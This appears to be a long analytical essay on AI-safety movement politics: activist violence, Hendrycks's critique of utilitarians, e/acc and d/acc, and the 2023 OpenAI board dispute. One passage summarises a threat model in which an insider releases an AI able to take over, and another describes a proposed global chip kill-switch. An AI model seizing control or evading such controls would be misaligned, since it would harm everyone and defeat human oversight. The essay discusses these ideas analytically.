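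In the early hours of 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence". Others in AI safety also quickly condemned it, while many people outside the field celebrated on social media.

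Earlier, in November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an activist from another group, Stop AI, allegedly made a threat. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had also parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, just over two weeks after hiring him, because clips had surfaced of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language.

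Someone who believes that everyone will die unless the AI companies stop may well conclude that violence is justified. But messages on a public server don't show that PauseAI encouraged the suspect, and Transformer points out that decades of dire climate warnings haven't led to the violence one would expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. Lawful protest may even give angry people an alternative to violence. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks a confrontational wing can help a movement, as Insulate Britain's roadblocks did by drawing attention to home insulation, but that violence can bring the whole movement down.

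### Two essays in AI Frontiers

In late 2026 two essays accused effective altruists of being a danger or an obstacle. Both appeared in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that CAIS publishes. CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, wrote one of them. He has also had a role at Elon Musk's xAI, a rival of Anthropic, for a salary of $1 a year and no shares, according to TIME. CAIS itself grew partly with money from two effective altruist donors, Open Philanthropy and FTX.

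Hendrycks's essay *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) is about total utilitarianism, the theory that people should maximise the total wellbeing of all beings that can feel. The theory gives humans no special weight, so if AIs could feel, and could get far more pleasure than people from the same resources, it would imply giving them nearly everything. Hendrycks cites a paper in which Carl Shulman and Bostrom consider a compromise that would give such AIs 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. He compares the human share to a terrarium, though 0.01% of the stars in the Milky Way would be at least 10 million. He lists people at Anthropic with ties to effective altruism, including the Amodeis, Holden Karnofsky and Amanda Askell, and says that effective altruists also lead alignment work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

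Hendrycks accepts that perhaps none of these people would endorse human extinction, but worries about what they would do if they had to choose. If the public voted to keep humans in control of society, a utilitarian at an AI company might believe this would deprive future AIs of an enormous amount of happiness. That person might then release an AI able to take over, accepting some risk of human extinction. Hendrycks therefore calls utilitarian influence a "severe insider threat". He suggests that the government block this influence once AI can do most AI research and the companies depend less on particular employees. He would replace utilitarianism with Eigenism, a theory in which people care more about those they are more closely connected to.

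On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* praised the essay as well-informed and urged effective altruists to have an answer ready. Commenters replied that the movement was almost obsessively concerned with preventing extinction. One argued that even someone who wanted a universe of happy AIs would have to solve alignment first, because a misaligned AI would pursue some arbitrary goal instead. Another complained that Hendrycks rejected impartiality because he disliked its conclusions, as slave owners would have done. Eigenism has odd conclusions too, since by one commenter's reading the paper that sets it out gives the family dog about three-quarters of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined.

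Hendrycks has little evidence that anyone at these companies would make the choice he fears. His main figures are estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and another 5% because it would be fitter to survive. Those estimates cover the whole industry, not effective altruists in particular, and whom people marry or live with is weak evidence of their views on Bostrom's paper. Still, one person with enough access could do great harm, which is a good reason to put controls on everyone who handles the most capable systems, whatever their philosophy.

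The other essay came out on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruists are too entangled with the companies, and too willing to let AI inherit the future, to stop them. Williams wants "humanists" to lead instead. The claim about entanglement is the better supported of the two, since much of the new money that safety groups hope for depends on Anthropic's share price. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objected the next day that the sale had enriched many employees who were effective altruists or sympathetic to them.

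The month before, Olvera (2026) had defended the movement in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, saying that critics judge it by its loudest minority. Its members have helped save about 340,000 lives through GiveWell, and many of them, even in AI safety, don't believe that AI will kill everyone. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the movement cares only about AI, but it also supports Williams's argument, because people who don't expect extinction are unlikely to lead a campaign to ban superintelligence.

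MIRI's campaign is a better reply to Williams, since Jaan Tallinn has supported MIRI despite investing early in Anthropic. Williams could fairly answer that such donors are rare, and that groups wanting a halt have far less money than those working with the companies.

### Which strategy has achieved more?

So far the inside strategy has achieved more. Transformer credits it with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute, and testing and transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act. Safety staff at the companies have also won computing power for alignment research. But President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and by late 2025 the EU was planning to weaken and delay its law. A federal bill proposed in June 2026 could give safety advocates many of the things they most want, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, but it would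 also stop states from regulating AI model development for three years.

The outside strategy has produced no comparable law. Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 69* (2026) said in April that the public mood had hardened into fear and anger. The strategy may deserve some credit for that, but worries about jobs and data centres probably did more than any protest. Its supporters can argue that they have had much less time and money. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the campaign against slavery in Britain, which took 20 years to end the slave trade and about three decades more to abolish slavery itself. MIRI's staff would be moderately surprised if superhuman AI were still two decades away, so their campaign has to succeed faster.

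Anthropic's influence on its rivals would be clearest when it changes a safety practice that no government has asked for. If rivals copy it when it tightens its rules but not when it loosens them, its presence is probably making the industry safer. If they copy it only when it loosens them, opponents of working with AI companies are right about its influence. Anthropic would face a harder test if it found a serious danger in a new model just as a competitor was about to overtake it. The strategy of working inside AI companies depends on Anthropic holding the model back even then.

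PauseAI could test its methods by campaigning in randomly chosen congressional districts. It could then compare how many voters contact their representatives, and how those representatives vote, in districts with and without campaigns.

If Congress did pass a strict law, both sides would claim credit for it. Protesters who demand a complete halt can make a shorter delay look moderate, and experts with contacts in government may then write the bill. The best evidence of who deserved more credit would be what persuaded the legislators who changed their minds. It would favour the inside strategy if they mostly cited test results and expert advice, and the protesters if they mostly cited angry voters.

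## How accelerationism formed in opposition to effective altruism

Accelerationists object to both the inside and the outside strategy because they don't want anyone to hold AI companies back. Their online movement, e/acc, began partly as a joke about effective altruists. In early 2022, a few pseudonymous Twitter users talked in the site's live audio rooms, often at three or four in the morning, with perhaps 20 people present. Two of them, "Beff Jezos" and "bayeslord", recall bonding by mocking effective altruists and AI safety in *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), the transcript of a later conversation. Another member came up with the name "effective accelerationism" to troll effective altruism, which was popular at the time.

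They were also seriously worried about constant surveillance and a much stronger world government. A 2019 paper by Nick Bostrom had considered both among the ways that might save civilisation if some future invention let almost anyone cause mass destruction. The paper was more an analysis than a plan, but bayeslord took it as a recommendation. Sam Bankman-Fried was gaining political influence at the time, and bayeslord feared that people with such ideas would soon have the money to carry them out.

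### From a joke to investors' profiles

Jezos announced e/acc in May 2022 in a tweet that he later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost", according to *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic history in The New Atlantis. In July he and bayeslord set out its beliefs in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. In a footnote, they acknowledge that Nick Land, a British philosopher, had already described capitalism as a form of intelligence. In Land's writing of the 1990s, capitalism remakes the world for its own ends and eventually leaves humans behind. The e/acc founders kept the idea of an intelligent market but were optimistic about it.

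Many older accelerationists had hoped that speeding up capitalism would break it, and some were unimpressed by e/acc. *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), a post on the blog Xenogothic, dismisses it as "a centrist accelerationism". Garry Tan, president of the start-up programme Y Combinator, had objected to the blogger's account of the movement, saying that he himself was a moderate Democrat and that e/acc was nonpartisan. Others traced e/acc to the Extropian mailing lists, where Yudkowsky had also started out. A supporter wrote in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* that it covered everything he used to discuss there.

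Tan, Marc Andreessen and several founders took up the cause, some by adding "e/acc" to their Twitter names. So did Jim O'Neill, a science investor who became deputy health secretary in 2025. When Andreessen joined the founders' conversation in early 2023, he wasn't sure he counted as "a full effective accelerationist". Jezos replied "Nailed it" when Andreessen said that society's main problem since the 1970s had been stagnation, and that slow growth turned politics into a fight over who got what.

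On 1 December 2023, *Who Is @BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023) identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a former Google engineer. Verdon had founded Extropic, a start-up developing AI hardware, so he stood to gain from the growth he was promoting.

### Four arguments for going faster

The founders rarely set out their reasoning step by step, but most of it fits into four arguments.

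| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamics | The universe favours matter that is good at capturing and using energy. Life, intelligence and markets keep getting better at this. | People should help the process along. |
| Cost of delay | Technology has saved a vast number of lives. AI could bring cures and growth sooner. | Slowing AI kills people. |
| Concentrated control | Only a very powerful authority could restrain AI. Such authorities make terrible mistakes and are hard to remove. | Controlling AI is more dangerous than building it. |
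| Distrust of regulators | The economy is too complex for officials to predict. Established firms bend rules in their own favour. | Competing firms should work out how to use AI. |

The thermodynamic argument relies on the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that a flow of energy can push matter into arrangements that absorb and dissipate energy well. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* also cites a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", which treats three separate results as one. The most relevant, by Gavin Crooks, compares a process with its exact reverse. If the process wastes an amount of energy D as heat at temperature T, it is e^(D/kT) times as likely as the reverse, where k is Boltzmann's constant. When D is ten times kT, the ratio is about 22,000. This explains why wasteful processes are hard to undo, but the equation has no term for intelligence, and processes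 such as forest fires are also wasteful. England's proposal also depends on how easily matter can reach each arrangement, so the most wasteful one doesn't always form.

Even if the physics were correct, the conclusion would still need a moral premise, that people ought to want whatever the universe favours. A reader of the *Notes* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because nature "wills" that her body should feed other living things. The doctor might be right about the biology, but that would be no reason to let her die. And if the "will of the universe" is inevitable, nobody needs to help bring it about, while if people can choose a different outcome, they need some other way to decide which is better.

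A more modest version of the argument, which doesn't appeal to cosmic purposes, is that societies that stop growing tend to lose out to those that don't, so anyone who values freedom or knowledge should want the societies that protect them to grow. This is reasonable, but its goal comes from human values, and it doesn't support growth that would destroy them. The *Notes* go further, declaring "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence. They dismiss the fear that unconscious machines might replace people by claiming that conscious machines would outcompete unconscious ones, which nobody has shown. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a LessWrong post, says it is a smear to claim that Verdon would accept a murderous AI, because he thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less. Dan Hendrycks has made a very similar accusation against utilitarians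 at AI companies, and effective altruists have given much the same answer.

The harm caused by delay is a much better argument. Vitalik Buterin, who rejects much of e/acc, points out that the gains in life expectancy over the past century far exceed the setbacks from two world wars. He also thinks drug regulators count the 20 people who die in a bad trial but overlook the 200,000 who die waiting for a treatment. But many people worried about extinction want both faster drug approvals and slower work on superintelligence, which is consistent because the balance of lives saved and lives risked differs between technologies.

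Verdon argued in the Twitter conversation that anyone who wants to slow a system has to suppress variety in it, so slowing and controlling are the same goal. AI could make such control permanent by doing the work of the informers, police and soldiers whose cooperation a dictator now needs. But rapid development may also concentrate power, if one company pulls far ahead and uses its AI to improve the next one. In 2023 Buterin asked his followers on three platforms whether they would prefer a ten-year delay in advanced AI or a ten-year monopoly on it by a company, a government or an international body. A majority chose delay in all nine polls. His followers are hardly typical, but many are libertarians about technology, and their fear of central control led them to prefer delay.

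The *Notes* argue that officials should leave markets alone, using a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher that average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. Suppose half of an economy consists of firms growing at 10% a year and the other half of firms not growing at all. The average growth rate is 5%, and it rises by 0.25 percentage points a year as the faster firms take a larger share. If the two halves grow at 6% and 4%, the average is the same but rises by only 0.01 points a year. Variety is therefore valuable, and a regulator who makes every firm alike destroys it. However, the theorem assumes that bad variants shrink while the rest carry on. A failed start-up fits that assumption, but an engineered plague or an AI that nobody can stop might leave no competitors to learn from the mistake.

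Distrust of regulators is well supported in some cases. Buterin defended SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill of 2024, against the charge that it threatened open-source software, but later thought it too closely tied to the technology of the time. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for a reported $6 million. This supports writing rules that don't depend on training costs much more than it supports having no rules. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen lists asbestos and ozone-depleting gases among the dangerous technologies that people have successfully restricted, even when whole industries depended on them.

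### Andreessen's list of enemies

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) turned these ideas into a creed. Andreessen published it on his firm's website on 16 October. Its roughly 5,200 words are mostly short declarations beginning "We believe". It first rejects as "Lies" the claims that technology destroys jobs and ruins the environment, then presents as "Truth" the claim that civilisation depends on technology. It argues that only technology can keep an economy growing, that markets are the best way to produce technology, and that together they form what Land called the "techno-capital machine". Andreessen insists that this machine "works for us", which Land never promised. He presents AI as the next stage and calls the deaths it could have prevented, had nobody slowed it down, "a form of murder".

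That charge resembles effective altruist reasoning. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired the movement, argued in 1972 that letting a distant stranger die when one could easily help is as bad as letting a nearby child drown. Andreessen applies a harsher version of this argument to people who delay a technology, but not to investors who could have bought malaria nets. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, which he calls philanthropy "by a 50:1 ratio". But if 98% of the benefits go to other people, a company may also bear very little of the harm it causes, and so have too little financial reason to be careful.

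In the section called "The Enemy", Andreessen writes that the enemies are bad ideas and "not bad people". He alleges that a "demoralization campaign" has run for six decades under names that include "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". This list groups people who fear extinction with AI ethics researchers, who often consider that fear a distraction. He also names socialism, bureaucracy, universities, regulatory capture, monopolies and the Precautionary Principle, the rule that new technologies should be proven safe before wide use. He doesn't answer any particular argument about AI risk, and he weakens his distinction between ideas and people by describing the people who hold these ideas as "captured" and full of resentment.

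Andreessen calls techno-optimism a material philosophy rather than a political one. Meyer (2023) reasonably doubts this in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, since the manifesto condemns central planning and says a universal basic income would turn people into "zoo animals". One passage adapts the Futurist manifesto of Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who later helped write the founding programme of Italian Fascism, replacing poetry with "technology". Andreessen's manifesto also lists Marinetti among its "patron saints". Toscano (2026), in *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, treats his inclusion as enthusiasm for fascism, which seems too strong a conclusion because the list also includes Bertrand Russell and Andy Warhol. Verdon and bayeslord are listed too, under their Twitter names.

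The manifesto praises free debate and challenges to authority. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Andreessen earlier that year, published a critical reply, and Andreessen then blocked him on Twitter, according to the Wikipedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

### Labels and what they were worth

By adding a few characters to their Twitter names, people could show other users, including possible investors, whose side they were on. Studio Dirt quotes a Twitter user who called such labels "pronouns for tech people". The motto, "accelerate or die", left little room for a moderate position.

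The hostile names worked in the same way. "Doomer" was already internet slang for someone gloomy about the future. "Decel" echoes "incel", an insult for men who can't find a partner, and "safetycel" does so more plainly. Such names let people treat a claim about risk as a character flaw instead of answering it. They also lump together a protester who wants AI development halted, an Anthropic engineer who helps build frontier AI, and an official who wants companies to report accidents.

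People in the new group gained status by building things and joking about those who didn't. In the Twitter conversation, Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, asked whether anyone could name a rationalist who had made something useful. Bayeslord suggested Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. He also said the founders had been too busy to write "50,000 word lesswrong rebuttals", and that saying little had left critics with less to attack. This vagueness helped e/acc to spread, though it would have counted against a writer on LessWrong, where people gain status by making long, careful arguments.

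Verdon described the movement as a weapon of "memetic warfare", meant to spread optimism among talented friends who had become depressed by reading about AI doom. Despite their reckless jokes, both founders said they supported work on aligning AI with human welfare, and bayeslord compared that work to reliability engineering. The musician Grimes warned them in March 2023 that they were frightening people at nonprofits into demanding regulation.

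E/acc gave investors a flattering account of their work, in which backing a start-up was a moral duty as well as a way to get rich. It also gave them an audience of ambitious engineers and a moral case to use in lobbying. The venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale interviewed Verdon on his podcast and, in his summary of the episode, called e/acc "the antidote" to dystopian fiction. Nobody has shown that the label brought any firm better deals, and investors had opposed regulation long before it existed. Molly White argues in Citation Needed that effective altruism and e/acc both put a thin layer of philosophy over Silicon Valley's usual impulses. Her description fits the investors better than it fits Verdon, who was talking about entropy before they took notice.

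### Buterin's third position

Buterin published *My techno-optimism* (2023) six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto, and days after OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman. He thanked Nate Soares of MIRI and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, for comments. His proposal, d/acc, is to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, provided they don't give power to a central authority. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Buterin credits effective altruists with the underlying idea, which they call differential technology development. He also describes d/acc as a more selective kind of e/acc.

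His model is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to invade and so helped it survive without a strong central government. Technology might give other societies similar protection. He recommends air filters, cheap tests and open-source vaccines against pandemics. Balvi, a fund created from the same windfall of Shiba Inu coins that enriched the Future of Life Institute, pays for such work. To protect against hackers, he wants secure hardware and cryptography that lets people prove a fact about themselves without revealing who they are. To counter misinformation, he likes Community Notes, which attaches corrections to tweets when users who normally disagree with each other find them helpful.

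The follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), describes a hypothetical outbreak in 2042. Pocket air testers warn people when the virus is present, filters have already removed much of it, and 60% of people wear masks when warned and stay at home if infected. Each case then leads to fewer than one new case on average, and the outbreak dies away without any mandate.

Buterin found especially compelling the objection that if superintelligence is only a few years away, there isn't time to build all these defences, and someone must also slow the dangerous work. In 2025 he proposed legal liability for the harm AI does, covering the people who use, deploy or develop it and perhaps also the owners of any equipment it hijacks. If that proved too weak, he would accept a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies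 all signed a permission each week. The signatures would apply to every chip or to none, so no government could exempt its own army.

This is more drastic than most laws that safety groups have supported. It also fits awkwardly with d/acc's dislike of central power, since any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. Buterin regards both measures as temporary, because work that needs a supercomputer today may need only a laptop five years later.

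Other objections concern what happens without such a switch. New technologies usually repair the damage done by earlier ones, but this requires people to survive the damage. Many tools help attackers as well as defenders. An AI that finds flaws in software, for example, can help to fix or exploit them. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* argues that the plan relies on builders' restraint and other people's approval, when incentives tend to shape culture in the long run. Nielsen makes the related objection that Buterin says profit alone won't produce the right technologies but doesn't explain how to change the market so that it will. Buterin has since proposed new ways to fund public goods, though none yet operates at close to the scale of venture capital.

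Even so, d/acc has attracted people from both sides. 80,000 Hours, a careers service that gets much of its money from Coefficient Giving, interviewed Buterin and promoted a "def/acc" programme for founders of defensive technology companies. Participants received living expenses for 12 weeks, and the organisers received an option to invest $250,000 in each company. The programme gave safety-minded engineers something to build, which Buterin thinks they never got from the message "you should just stop".

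### What remained by 2026

As an organised group, e/acc had largely faded by 2026. It had never had much organisation, with no membership list, no grants and little for supporters to do except post online. Large meetups in London appear to have stopped, and many supporters had joined the broader Tech Right. Verdon still had a prominent part in *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary, perhaps because film-makers who interview people worried about AI also want a colourful opponent.

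Several people close to the movement joined the government, including Krishnan, who became a White House adviser on AI, and O'Neill. In February 2025 Vice-President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", a view consistent with Andreessen's manifesto. Andreessen had also moved towards Trump, which the New York Times linked to President Biden's proposed minimum tax on billionaires. None of this proves that e/acc changed policy, because many Republicans already disliked regulation and wanted to stay ahead of China.

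The ideas that lasted were the ones that suited investors and officials: that delay does harm, that regulation mostly protects incumbents, and that rivals will press ahead anyway. Andreessen's firm reissued its podcast episode about the manifesto on 1 January 2026. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, Maréchal (2026) complains that mainstream discussion now takes for granted that AI will transform everything and that people can only adapt. She finds a related belief in SpaceX's pitch to investors before its share sale in June 2026. The pitch relied heavily on the claim that superhuman AI was close.

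Few people in Washington adopted e/acc's ideas about thermodynamics or its indifference to biological life. The founders' fear of central control also became harder to apply once their allies held office. Buterin had asked in 2023 whether supporting e/acc, with its enthusiasm for military technology, meant betting on the American government's morals "present and future".

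## The OpenAI board dispute of November 2023

In November 2023, a month after Andreessen published his manifesto, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, then reinstated him within five days. Accelerationists blamed effective altruists within hours of the dismissal, and much of Silicon Valley came to agree. Sworn testimony from 2025 and 2026 supports only part of that account.

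### Who controlled OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money for computing power. The nonprofit's board controlled both, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board. OpenAI's charter put the directors' duty to humanity first. A majority of directors could remove any other director by signing a document, without notice or a formal meeting.

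The board had nine members at the start of 2023, so a majority required five votes. Three members left during the year, reducing the majority to four. The remaining six were Altman; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

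Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, which records his testimony of October 2025. He gave it in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accused Altman of betraying the nonprofit's mission. (OpenAI also used this case to subpoena nonprofits that had criticised it.)

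### Five days

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed the document dismissing Altman (Hayden Field, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, 2026). They told him by video call around noon the next day and announced it publicly minutes later, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Microsoft had almost no warning. The four also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that evening. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

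On Saturday, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman and that this would go against its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that destroying it would be consistent with the mission. That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of both companies. Sutskever remembered Anthropic's leaders sounding excited on a call but raising practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended.

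Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, which meant many of the staff had money at stake too. Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the board instead hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. "Sam this is very bad," Murati texted Altman at about 2:30 on Monday morning.

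Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. About 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. The offer made the threat believable, because the staff could leave and keep working together. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed and later testified that he was trying to save the company, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*.

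Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, without a board seat for the time being, and agreed to an investigation. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him.

Some of the 97% of OpenAI staff who signed the letter did so because they worried about safety, so the figure doesn't measure support for faster AI. According to an account on Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

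### How it became a battle between two movements

Eight hours after Altman's firing, a young AI entrepreneur named Christian Lewis called it "the doomer terrorist opening salvo". Andreessen tweeted "E/Acc!", and Verdon predicted that nobody would trust "doomers" again. Dodds collected these reactions in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, soon blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism in an essay for The Information. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

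Two of the four directors did have ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, which later provided most of the money to start her research centre. She joined OpenAI's board in 2021, the year Holden Karnofsky gave up the seat he had taken when Open Philanthropy made its grant. McCauley sat on the British board of Effective Ventures. Neither Sutskever, who worried about superintelligence, nor D'Angelo was known as an effective altruist. Shear's appointment added to the suspicion, because he had recently called for slower AI development and put the chance of a catastrophe between 5% and 50%.

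The directors did little to correct this impression. They had given one vague sentence of explanation, while the accelerationists had spent more than a year describing effective altruists as people who wanted to stop progress. Shear wrote on Monday that the board hadn't removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, but by then the other story had been circulating for three days.

When OpenAI's lawyers questioned Sutskever in 2025, they asked him to confirm a series of ties linking Toner to Open Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy to Karnofsky, and Karnofsky, through his marriage, to Anthropic's leaders. These ties are real, but they can't show why the four board members voted as they did.

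### What the directors complained about

Toner and McCauley have given much the same explanation since they left. Toner testified that the board acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than on any single event. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) noted in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that Toner first learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them.

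Sutskever wrote down his evidence before the vote, so it is harder to dismiss as an excuse made up afterwards. His 52-page memo to the other three directors began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it by disappearing email and withheld it from Altman, who he thought would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

Most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, who testified that her concerns were "completely management related". But one of her complaints was also about safety. She said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's legal staff had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*.

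| Complaint about Altman | Who made it | About candour? | About safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He told different executives opposite things | Murati, Sutskever | Yes | No |
| He hid his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund from the board | Toner | Yes | No |
| He didn't tell the board that ChatGPT was coming | Toner | Yes | Indirectly |
| He gave the board inaccurate information about safety procedures | Toner | Yes | Yes |
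| He wrongly said a model could skip safety review | Murati | Yes | Yes |

A director who didn't fear that AI would cause human extinction could still object to everything in the table. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's board can't accept false statements about a safety review, even if the model turns out to be safe. Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour and had asked him to assume that their version of events was true, but the principle is hardly controversial.

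The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, reached a similar view of the cause. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI has never published a full report, and the directors who oversaw the inquiry owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. Still, OpenAI did not blame reckless "doomers" in the summary, even though a board friendly to Altman had some reason to do so.

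### Where safety did matter

Some evidence suggests that concerns about AI safety did contribute to the dispute. Fortune (2024) reported that Sutskever had raised alarms about Altman's inattention to the risks of AI. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists among the board's red flags the release of GPT-4 in India, where Microsoft had tested the model before OpenAI's safety board approved it. During the crisis, Murati texted Altman that the directors didn't care if everyone quit and just didn't want his "hand on agi".

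A dispute about safety also helped to ruin Toner's relationship with Altman. In October 2023 she co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. In a May 2024 interview covered by Fortune (2024), she said Altman had then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper, and at one point he told Altman he supported removing her. He was also "very unhappy" about the proposed merger with Anthropic. Sutskever, who brought the case against Altman, would therefore have been an unlikely ally in any effective altruist plot to take over OpenAI.

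The vote count doesn't support the claim of a takeover either, because Toner and McCauley held two of the board's six votes and removing Altman took four. But Sutskever and D'Angelo couldn't have removed him without the two women, so their presence on the board mattered, whatever their reasons for voting as they did.

Their beliefs probably do more to explain how much they were prepared to lose. Most directors would dread the collapse of an $86 billion company, but one who thought OpenAI might endanger everyone could accept it, and might also trust Anthropic with the technology. Toner testified that merging with Anthropic was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to Lopatto (2026). Even so, a director could have reached both positions by reading OpenAI's charter, in which the company promised to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that came close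 to building AGI first.

The witnesses all had interests of their own. Murati and Sutskever now run competing AI companies. Sutskever still owns a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. He admitted believing Murati's material without checking it with the people it described, and he said the board's process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced. Altman told the jury that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

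On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court therefore never settled whether Altman deserved the directors' distrust, and the evidence on that question is much weaker than the evidence on why they said they had lost trust in him. The complete memo and WilmerHale's interviews could show how often the directors discussed extinction or the speed of development before they voted.

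### What effective altruists lost

The dispute came almost exactly a year after FTX collapsed. The fraud there had already made effective altruists look like poor judges of donors. The dispute gave founders and investors a reason to fear having them on boards, because they seemed willing to wreck a successful company for an idea. Unlike the fraud, it also supported the accelerationists' main charge, that effective altruists would use whatever power they got to stop AI. Nobody measured how much the dispute changed opinion in Silicon Valley, and many people had already stopped calling themselves effective altruists because of FTX.

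The dispute was also a setback for people who hoped to make AI safer by working inside the companies. Two people from Open Philanthropy's wider circle had helped to use the board's greatest power, to fire the chief executive, and both were off the board within a week. Dan Hendrycks told Dodds that the episode showed competition and corporate power mattered more than anyone's ideology.

The directors' tactics make this an imperfect test. They relied on Murati's evidence and needed her to lead the company, but they hadn't secured her support. Toner complained that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn’t realize that she was the wind". The board might have kept more of the staff if it had published its evidence on the first day and Murati had been willing to defend it.

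### The new board and the departures of 2024

Campbell testified that she was concerned because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 along with three new members, whose backgrounds were mainly in business, law and philanthropy. That August the board added Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, and his appointment partly answers her concern.

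Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then broke up the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and moved to Anthropic. Murati left in September. Campbell left at the end of the year after OpenAI closed her team, which had studied how to prepare for AGI.

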